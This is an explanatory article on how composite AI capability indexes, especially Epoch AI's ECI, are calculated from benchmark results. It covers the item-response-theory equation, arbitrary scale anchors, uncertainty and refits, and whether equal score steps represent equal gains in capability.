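# Interpreting composite AI capability scores: can a single number be mapped to human-level performance?

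## What is a composite capability score, and how is it calculated?

A composite capability score is a single number that sums up how well a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system, or model, does across many tests. Researchers compare models mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark gives a model a result between 0 and 100%, and a composite index combines the results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Overview* states that the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks.

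The index ranks AI models, and in November 2026 the highest score was 174. Because of how the score is calculated, readers can't tell from that number alone what the model can do or how it compares with a person.

### The limits of single benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, says that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that, across the field, AI is improving faster than the evaluations built to measure it.

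Benchmark results bunch together at the bottom of the range as well as the top. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

As benchmarks saturate, harder ones replace them, which makes it difficult to compare AI models over time. A direct comparison requires scores on the same benchmark, and a model from 2023 may have hardly any benchmarks in common with one from 2026.

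If one pupil gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one, the marks alone don't show who is stronger. But if enough other pupils sat both exams, an examiner can use their marks to work out how much harder the second exam was and correct for it. Item response theory, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, calculates this correction by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. Its input is a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, treats as the common form of every AI evaluation. Many cells can be empty, as long as enough test-takers and questions overlap.

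Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short summary of the paper for general readers, draws a parallel with chess, where players and puzzles both have ratings. A player whose rating equals a puzzle's should solve it about half the time.

### From test results to a score

In the Rosetta Stone paper each AI model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. One equation connects them:

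expected result = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it gives 0.5, at x = 2 about 0.88 and at x = −2 about 0.12. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. At the far right, the benchmark has saturated.

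Difficulty is therefore the capability at which an AI model should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues note that guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, so the true curve starts above zero and difficulty marks the curve's midpoint rather than a score of 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which asks for programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. An AI model with a capability score of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, multiplying the slope by this gap gives 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and σ(0.966) is 0.72, so the model's expected result is 72%. On WeirdML the product is only 0.368, and the expected result is 59%. A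 model at 140 has a higher expected result on WeirdML, about 39%, than on ARC-AGI, about 25%. Raising the expected result from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

To produce an index, the calculation runs the other way, from results to capability. Suppose a new AI model gets 72% on ARC-AGI and 50% on WeirdML. Its capability would be about 150 based on ARC-AGI alone and 145.4 based on WeirdML alone. No single number reproduces both results. The original fit used least squares, which picks the number that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual results. Here, that number is about 149. It is close to the ARC-AGI answer because, around this point, a small change in capability changes the ARC-AGI result much more than the WeirdML result. Benchmarks whose results change steeply with capability near an AI model's level therefore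 carry the most weight, without anyone assigning that weight by hand.

The real calculation has to find the difficulties and slopes at the same time as the capabilities. Ho and colleagues worked from 1,324 results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have held 6,802 results, so about four cells in five were empty. Some of the results came from Epoch AI's own test runs, which used a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources, whose set-ups varied. The team left out any AI model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since so little data ties an AI model only loosely to the rest. (The published index now requires at least four results between 10% and 90%. A result near either end is compatible with a wide range of capabilities and adds little.)

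Every capability and difficulty started at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimization routine then adjusted all 255 numbers to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large values, usually within seconds. The data did not include release dates or computing power, but the estimated capabilities still rise steadily over time. The ranking also broadly matches what users of these AI models would expect, with GPT-5 above o3, for example.

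Textbook item response theory uses results on individual questions, each marked right or wrong, but the Rosetta Stone fit uses each AI model's average score on a benchmark. For example, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU has about 16,000 questions but enters the fit as one percentage per model. Ho and colleagues chose averages because question-level results are not public for many benchmarks. This choice makes the benchmarks' weights somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, its influence on the scores would roughly double, even though the questions were the same.

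Using a single number for capability is a larger simplification, because an AI model may be strong at programming and weak at reading images, or the reverse. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot capture this, and say they wanted to see whether the simplest version would give informative results. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score while being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

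### The arbitrary zero and unit

The equation does not determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. It depends on capability and difficulty only through the gap between them, so adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no expected result. Stretching the scale also changes nothing if the slopes shrink to match. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the product of slope and gap the same. The ARC-AGI example gives the same result on three different scales.

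| Scale | Capability | Difficulty | Slope | Slope × gap | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI as published | 150 | 145.4 | 0.21 | 0.966 | 72% |
| Every value lowered by 100 | 50 | 45.4 | 0.21 | 0.966 | 72% |
| Every value doubled, slopes halved | 300 | 290.8 | 0.105 | 0.966 | 72% |

Test results cannot determine which of these scales to use. Somebody has to set the scale by choosing two values, much as the makers of thermometers chose 0 and 100 degrees for the freezing and boiling points of water. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. A score of 150 is 15% higher than a score of 130, but if every score is lowered by 100, the same two AI models score 50 and 30, and the difference becomes 67%.

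Ho and colleagues fixed the scale using a benchmark, WinoGrande, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. In these raw units, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 2.65, and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. Because WinoGrande anchors the scale, the equation converts a raw score directly into an expected result on that benchmark, about 93% for GPT-5 and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A raw score therefore had a concrete meaning, but only in terms of a test that was already too easy for the leading AI models.

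Epoch AI set the scale of its published index using two AI models, instead of a benchmark as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a 2026 Bayesian revision of the method kept both values. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI calls it arbitrary. It says the two values put the scores in a convenient range and that it may revisit them.

Epoch AI also compares the index to an IQ test, because both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. But their scales are set differently. IQ scores are scaled to a human population, with the average set at 100 and a fixed standard deviation, so a score of 130 gives a person's position relative to that population. Epoch AI instead set 130 on the ECI scale as the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

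The two reference models are 20 ECI points apart and 2.65 − 1.81 = 0.84 raw units apart, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points (20 / 0.84). A raw score C therefore converts to an ECI score of roughly 130 + 24 × (C − 1.81). A raw score of zero, the difficulty of WinoGrande, converts to about 87. Ho and colleagues found that leading AI models improved by 0.55 raw units a year, or about 13 ECI points.

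This rate is approximate, but good enough for comparing the paper's scores with the index. The 2.65 is GPT-5's score at its high reasoning setting, whereas Epoch AI originally assigned the 150 to the medium setting, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 24. Epoch AI has also since refitted the index on newer data. At this rate, the 1.60 raw units for OpenAI's GPT-4 convert to 125, while Globaia, a group that charts global trends, shows it at 122 on the ECI.

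### Averages and head-to-head ratings

A simpler way to merge benchmarks is to average their scores, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%, and the company decides how to divide that share among the category's evaluations. In coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of the total and Terminal-Bench 4.0 the other 10%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for the AI model Mistral Large 4. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

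Such an average has a maximum of 100 and is roughly the share of available marks that an AI model earned. Scores are hard to compare over time, because every AI model has to take the same tests and changing the tests changes what the number means. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* reported, although no AI model had become worse. For version 4.1, in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. Version 5 followed in the autumn, and in early November only 15 of the 110 AI models in Raschka's gallery had an overall score on it. Because of these changes, Globaia switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI for its chart of progress since 2023.

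Artificial Analysis now has a second index for comparisons over time, the "Progress Index", which appears in its *AI Trends*. The company describes it as an item response theory estimate across its evaluations, which is the same family of methods that Epoch AI uses.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, can be calculated without marked tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. Each vote counts as a game, and the ratings are calculated from the results. In the standard Elo system, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. These percentages follow the same S-shaped curve as the Rosetta Stone equation, with an opponent in place of the benchmark.

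The zero on an Elo scale is just as arbitrary. Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings, with AI judges in place of voters, for part of its knowledge-work category. It sets the scale by giving GPT-5.5 at its medium setting a rating of 1000. To include the ratings in its average, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2000, so a rating of 1000 counts as 25%. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI because its fit needs results between 0 and 1. Votes are also costly to gather, whereas the ECI can reuse existing results. For comparing AI models with people, the more serious drawback is that a vote records a preference between two answers, both of which may be wrong. A rating also reflects only how an AI model performs against the others in the pool.

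### Current scores

On Globaia's chart, the highest ECI score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same. Epoch AI's report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both models at the top of the index.

A score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, which is about one raw unit, or 1.2 times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest reading scores this way, by comparing them with the gaps between AI models that people have used. In their example, o1-mini at its high setting is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They acknowledge that people's impressions of how two models differ are vague and give little help in predicting which tasks an AI system two such jumps further on could perform.

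Interpreting a score more firmly requires an anchor, something familiar outside the index that corresponds to a point on its scale. The Rosetta Stone paper tried using the length of task that an AI model can complete. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* later added human baselines, the benchmark results of particular groups of people, to the same kind of fit. The index had no such anchor when Epoch AI launched it in late 2025. Epoch AI's staff wrote at the time that the scale had no human baseline and that no ECI value had been matched to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. Epoch AI also says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves.

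## What does a score predict about particular tests, and how firm is it?

The most direct way to interpret a score is to put it back into the equation that produced it and calculate the expected result on each benchmark. Epoch AI has plotted these expected results as curves for three mathematics tests. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for a competition that strong American high-school students take. The third test is FrontierMath, excluding its hardest problems, Tier 4.

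Epoch AI's data for these curves come from older AI models. On GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, Falcon-7B (composite score 95) got 7%, Mistral 7B (112) got 54%, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (126) got 92%. The same GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics. GPT-5 at its medium setting (150) got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

An expected result can differ from the percentage of questions that an AI model should get right, because the current index rescales results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that random guessing counts as zero, so on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, an expected result of 50% means getting 62.5% of the questions right. The index also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 turned out to have an error rate of 43%, so Epoch AI now treats 57% as full marks,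 which raises GPT-5's result from 25% to about 44%.

### The scatter around the curves

The shaded band around each curve shows how uncertain the average is at a given score. To produce the bands, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, refitted the curve to each sample and marked the middle 90% of the expected results. The bands do not show the range of results for individual AI models, and Epoch AI warns that some may fall outside them.

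The table compares AI models that had similar scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Benchmark | AI model | ECI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 104.2 | 66% |
| GSM8K | Falcon-40B | 104.4 | 25% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.6 | 73% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | o3-mini (medium) | 138.6 | 64% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Claude Opus 4.1 (no extended thinking) | 138.6 | 40% |
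| FrontierMath | GPT-5 mini (high) | 144.1 | 20% |
| FrontierMath | o3 (high) | 144.3 | 10% |
| FrontierMath | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview) | 146.2 | 10% |

The three AI models at 138.6 are less than a tenth of a point apart on the index, but their results on the test span 33 percentage points. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 mini's result was twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though its index score was lower. Turning on extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.1's index score by only two points, to 140.6, but raised its OTIS Mock AIME result from 40% to 69%.

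The Qwen2.5-Coder family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, does far better on GSM8K than other models with similar composite scores. Its smallest member, with a composite score of 84.5, got 35% on GSM8K, about the same as Llama 2-13B, which had a composite score of 105.4. Some of the scatter comes from specialisation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Whatever the reason in Qwen's case, a reader who knew only the composite score would have badly underestimated its GSM8K result.

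The predictions look better across the whole data set. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual results for each benchmark using R², which measures how much of the variation in results the fit reproduces (1 is a perfect match). R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Even with these R² values, individual predictions can be far off, because R² measures errors relative to the total variation, and AI models from several years vary widely. If results on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the typical error is about 11 points with an R² of 0.81 and about 13 with an R² of 0.71. That is accurate enough to tell a weak AI model from a strong one, but often not to rank two similar models on a particular test.

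### Testing the prediction on unseen results

The agreement between predicted and actual results is also partly circular, since the fit used those same results to calculate the scores. In the earlier example, the AI model with 72% on ARC-AGI and 50% on WeirdML had a best-fitting score of about 149, which predicts 68% and 57%. The ARC-AGI prediction is only four points off, but the ARC-AGI result had largely determined the score.

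Leaving that result out is a fairer test. WeirdML alone puts the AI model at 145.4, and at that score the equation predicts 50% on ARC-AGI, an error of 22 points. Real AI models have results on more benchmarks, so leaving one out would usually change their scores much less. The difference between the two errors still illustrates why a good match on the data used in the fit can't establish how well a score predicts a new test.

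A fair check would hide some results before the fit. The equation needs a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so an analyst can't simply hide all of a benchmark's results. Instead, the analyst could calculate every AI model's score without that benchmark, estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from half of the AI models' results on it, and then predict the results of the other half. A stricter version would estimate the difficulty and slope from older AI models and predict the results of newer ones, which is closer to how people use the index. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as a prediction from the most similar single benchmark. If they were not, merging dozens of benchmarks would not have helped with prediction.

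Such a check is more important when developers train towards benchmarks. If a developer has optimised an AI model for the tests in the index, its score will be too high, and so will the results it predicts on tests the developer did not target.

### Counting in jumps between known AI models

The other direct way to read a score is to measure it in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", which requires no test results. In the data behind the three curves, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one jump is 24 points. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is exactly one jump above GPT-5.

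The size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. The June 2023 version scores 122 in the same data, which makes the jump 28 points and puts Fable 5.2 only 0.86 of a jump above GPT-5. The jump also varies widely between tests. Results rose from 1% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, but GPT-4 already had 92% on GSM8K, which left only eight percentage points to gain.

Ho and colleagues chose AI models as the yardstick because people are more familiar with them than with benchmarks. But someone who used the two models for programming will remember a different jump between them than someone who used them to draft letters. The comparison gives readers who know both models a rough sense of the jump's size, but it doesn't give them anything that a test could confirm or refute.

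### How much one benchmark reveals about a score

How firm a score is depends on the benchmarks behind it, because a benchmark separates AI models well only near its own difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML share a difficulty of 145.4. Around that score, one ECI point changes the expected result by about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. Much higher up the scale, WeirdML separates models better because its slope is shallower. Between scores of 164 and 174, the expected result rises from 82% to 91% on WeirdML but only from 98.0% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

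Item response theory uses a quantity called information to measure how precisely a result locates a model's ability. For a question marked right or wrong, it equals slope² × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected result. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. By this measure, ARC-AGI is about seven times as informative as WeirdML for an AI model at 145.4, but WeirdML is about five times as informative for one at 174. An index made up mostly of benchmarks that are far too easy for the leading AI models will therefore place those models imprecisely, however many results it contains.

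New, very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. When every AI model scores close to 0%, the results fit either moderate difficulty with a steep slope or high difficulty with a shallow one. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. No AI model scored above 27% in the data behind Epoch AI's FrontierMath curve, so the upper part of that curve was an extrapolation. Predicted scores for stronger AI models were therefore probably least reliable on the kind of test that readers most want to know about.

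The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. In the example with ARC-AGI and WeirdML, doubling WeirdML's influence by entering it as two halves lowers the best-fitting score by only about half a point, but an index may contain many related tests. Epoch AI enters ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 separately, as it does FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4. It avoids some double counting by using only the new result when an AI model has taken both the old and the new version of a FrontierMath benchmark.

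Entering related tests separately also makes the score look more certain than it is. The equation treats the errors on different benchmarks as independent, but an AI model that is unusually good at visual puzzles will probably beat its prediction on both versions of ARC-AGI, so the second result partly repeats the first.

### Refits and moving scores

Epoch AI repeats the fit for all AI models and benchmarks together as new results come in, so an old AI model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The index has also grown since Epoch AI drew the three curves from 147 AI models and 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks now gives 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, although its overview page gives 41 benchmarks.

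OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 at its high setting in the older data, and 147.1 in Epoch AI's later data on leading AI models. The older score falls outside the later score's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Part of the rise may come from a rule change, because the index now takes an AI model's best result on each benchmark across all its settings. The score of o1-mini hardly changed, from 136.8 to 136.6, and its interval is wider, from 133.0 to 138.0.

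The leading AI models' scores changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had reached 166 by 23 October, with GPT-6 Astra still ahead. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, with GPT-6 Astra at 169.

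Those three points could have come from new test results for GPT-6 Astra, a refit on other AI models' results or a change of method. Epoch AI published a new method on 4 November, but Fable 5.1 had gained two points by then, which suggests the new method was not the only cause.

Epoch AI's scale can amplify such movements because it fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a refit moves those two closer together in raw units, every other distance on the scale stretches. For example, suppose the raw gap between them shrinks by 5% while all other AI models keep their raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI model at 166 then rises to about 168, and one at 174 rises to about 176. The leading AI models move most because they are farthest from the two fixed points.

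### The Bayesian revision

The method published in November treats uncertainty differently. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026, with Emilia Álvarez) presents better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of AI models as the method's main benefits. The earlier least-squares fit produced one best value for each AI model. The Bayesian fit produces many complete solutions, each with a plausible capability for every AI model and a plausible difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Epoch AI publishes each AI model's average capability across these solutions as its score, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of the values.

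Each solution covers all the AI models at once, so an analyst can count how often one model is ahead of another. If model A leads model B in 95% of the solutions, that is strong evidence that A is ahead, even if their published intervals overlap. The two reference models have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence, whereas the least-squares fit counted an error of ten percentage points the same on every benchmark. The noise estimate shows how far a single AI model's result should stray from the curve, which the bands around the older curves did not. The noise is largest at an expected result of 50% and shrinks towards both ends. If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 percentage points at 50%, it is 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. On that benchmark,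 about two thirds of AI models with an expected result of 72% should score between 63% and 81%.

Epoch AI describes the noise with a beta distribution, which covers results between 0% and 100% but not exactly 0% or 100%. It therefore clips the results, changing any above 99.9% to 99.9% and any below 0.1% to 0.1%. Within two weeks of the revision, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the scores depend on this choice.

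This is because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. On ARC-AGI, the equation gives 99% at a score of 167, 99.9% at 178 and 99.99% at 189, so each additional nine requires 11 more points. This hardly mattered under least squares, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% adds almost nothing to the squared error. But the beta distribution uses the logarithm of the distance from 100%, so moving the limit from 99.9% to 99.99% is a substantial change.

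Allowing for noise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Consider an AI model whose only result is 100% on ARC-AGI, and assume noise of 10 percentage points in the middle of the range, which is roughly the value Epoch AI's calculation starts from. The best-fitting score is about 163 with a limit of 99%, 167 with 99.9% and 169 with 99.99%.

Results on other benchmarks would reduce these differences, but the leading AI models now score at or near the maximum on several of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and the index includes both. The clipping limit therefore matters most at the top of the ranking, where the record of 174 is five points above the previous record.

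## Are equal steps on the scale equal gains in capability?

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the ECI record at the time by about three points. Claude Fable 5.2 later beat the previous record by five. Anyone who concludes that the later gain in capability was larger assumes that a point represents the same gain at 150 as at 170.

Whether equal steps are equal gains depends on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Places in a race are ordinal because the winner may have led by a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps also stand for equal amounts. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half as large after conversion to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero.

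The same exam marks can belong to different types of scale, depending on what they represent. Six correct answers out of ten is 50% more than four, but as a measure of mathematical ability, the marks show only who is probably better.

The ECI has no true zero, so it is not a ratio scale, but Epoch AI treats it as an interval scale. In its guidance, Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

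### Where the equal steps come from

The claim rests on the equation behind the index, in which each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of a result on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, whatever the AI model's starting capability. The odds are the result divided by its shortfall from 100%, so a result of 80% has odds of 80/20, or 4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, ten points multiply the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A rise in capability from 100 to 110 takes the expected result from 2.6% to 5.6%, and a rise from 140 to 150 takes it from 39% to 59%. The second gain is much larger in percentage points, but the odds grow by the same factor both times.

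Equal steps in this sense are not a discovery about AI models, because the same equation can be written on another scale. Replace each capability C by K = e^C and each difficulty D by B = e^D. Since e^(−slope × (C − D)) equals (B / K)^slope, the equation becomes

expected result = 1 / (1 + (B / K)^slope) = K^slope / (K^slope + B^slope)

This step is exact, and it leaves every expected result and prediction error unchanged. But adding one unit to C multiplies K by e, so equal steps on the old scale are equal ratios on the new one.

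Applying e^C to ECI values would give extremely large numbers, so the table uses a slower-growing exponential in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1 and the score doubles every ten ECI points. The slopes change to match.

| ECI | Exponential score | Expected result on WeirdML, on either scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 2.6% |
| 110 | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| 140 | 2 | 39% |
| 150 | 4 | 59% |

Both rises are ten points on the ECI, but on the exponential scale the upper rise is sixteen times as large as the lower. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both predict the same results. The rises are equal on the ECI because of a choice to write its equation with the difference between capability and difficulty instead of their ratio.

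Statisticians use both forms. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the standard equation for contests between two players first as a ratio of exponentials and then as a difference inside the logistic function. It also explains that a step measured in odds has the same meaning on every question if all the questions have the same slope. The question's difficulty then cancels out of any comparison between two test-takers, so one test-taker's odds are always the same multiple of the other's. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so a ten-point lead has no fixed size even in odds. It multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

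The S-shaped logistic curve is also a choice. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which performed about as well in cross-validation. The reported R² values were 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve. Under the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%, but under the logistic curve it takes twice as much.

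### The case against a meaningful axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale of capability itself. Lewis separates two steps in interpreting a score: from the measurement to the trait that the test measures, and from that trait to what the reader cares about. Positive correlations at both steps, even loose ones, are enough to conclude that one AI model is probably better than another. To conclude how much better it is, the reader needs both relationships to be almost as strict as a law of nature.

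Sprinting nearly meets that standard. Someone who needs 20 seconds for 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, because running time is almost the same thing as what people mean by "fast". Football does not meet the standard. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as well, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis compares benchmark scores to the football case, because even a perfect scale of answering mathematics questions would not be a scale of mathematical ability.

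The essay compares the ECI with IQ for this reason. Makers of classical IQ tests turn total marks into ranks and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. A rise from 85 to 100 takes a person from about the 16th percentile to the 50th, and a rise from 130 to 145 from about the 98th to the 99.9th. The bell curve defines these two rises as equal, as the logistic curve does for equal steps on the ECI.

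In at least one case, the sizes of the steps don't match what people found impressive. Lewis quotes Ho and colleagues' finding, from extending their fit to older AI models, that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Many people had felt the opposite. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis instead attributes the sizes of the steps to the equation itself. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, but it does show that nobody has confirmed, by asking people, that equal steps are "equally impressive".

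Lewis's other main objection is that people design benchmarks to show differences among current AI models and those expected soon, so the benchmarks change as the models do. In 2024, many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared alongside the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models improved mostly in those subjects, an index whose harder tests come mostly from those subjects will show them improving faster than a balanced index would.

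As evidence, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Lewis calls this far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really separate AI models more sharply, in which case the fit handles them correctly. Also, most of the tested models score around 150, so the slopes of much easier or harder benchmarks are estimated from results near 0% or 100%, which give little information about steepness.

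In an earlier, related check, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scores 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 raw units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the overall rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks at random leaves the mix of subjects roughly unchanged, so the check could not have detected a skew towards certain subjects that most of the new benchmarks share.

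### What the objection leaves standing

Every change of scale discussed here preserves the order of the AI models' scores, which is enough to compare some gaps as well as to rank the models. If one gap contains another, it is larger on any of these scales. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always larger than the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Lewis also accepts that the logistic curve matters little for the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks.

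A better reply is that the leading scores rise in roughly straight lines over time, even though the fit used no dates. This is a practical reason to prefer the ECI scale. Suppose the record is 150 and reaches 164 a year later. A straight line on the ECI predicts 178 for the year after. On the exponential scale from the table, the record goes from 4 to 10.6, and a straight line predicts 17.1, which converts to an ECI of 171. If straight lines on the ECI keep giving more accurate predictions, the ECI is the more convenient scale for forecasting, but equal steps on it still need not be equal gains in anything else.

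Temperature measurement had a similar history. A reader's reply to Lewis points out that a scale based on a gas and one based on electrical conductivity can both look linear yet agree only at the two points where their makers set them to match. Physicists eventually used a theory of heat to settle the matter, but there is no such theory of AI capability.

Many uses of the index do not require equal steps. For instance, Ho and colleagues estimated how fast training methods improve by grouping AI models with about the same capability and calculating how much less computing power the later ones had needed. The result is measured in units of computing, which have a true zero. The median estimate was a tenfold reduction per year, although estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the team considered this method unreliable. Its weakness was a shortage of data, which a different capability scale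 would not have fixed.

### Has progress accelerated?

Claims about acceleration hold only if equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. Epoch AI reports that the record score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Using data from 1 September 2026, it fitted one straight line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning ones, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

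Epoch AI says that the size of such a slope means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. That holds if we can choose only the scale's zero and unit, since a slope of 14 points a year is 2.3 times a slope of 6 in any unit. On the exponential scale, however, even a steady 14 points a year is an acceleration, because the score multiplies by 2.6 every year. Shrinking every point above 137 to less than half its size would be equally valid, and would give the two lines about the same slope without changing any expected result.

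The record-setting non-reasoning models score from 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from 137 to 162. These ranges hardly overlap, so we cannot compare how long each group took to climb the same stretch of the scale, a comparison that would not depend on whether equal steps are equal gains. We can only compare which group reached a given score first, which also doesn't depend on the size of the steps. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, and no non-reasoning model passed it until GPT-4.5, over five months later. Even that order is uncertain, because the two models' 90% intervals overlap.

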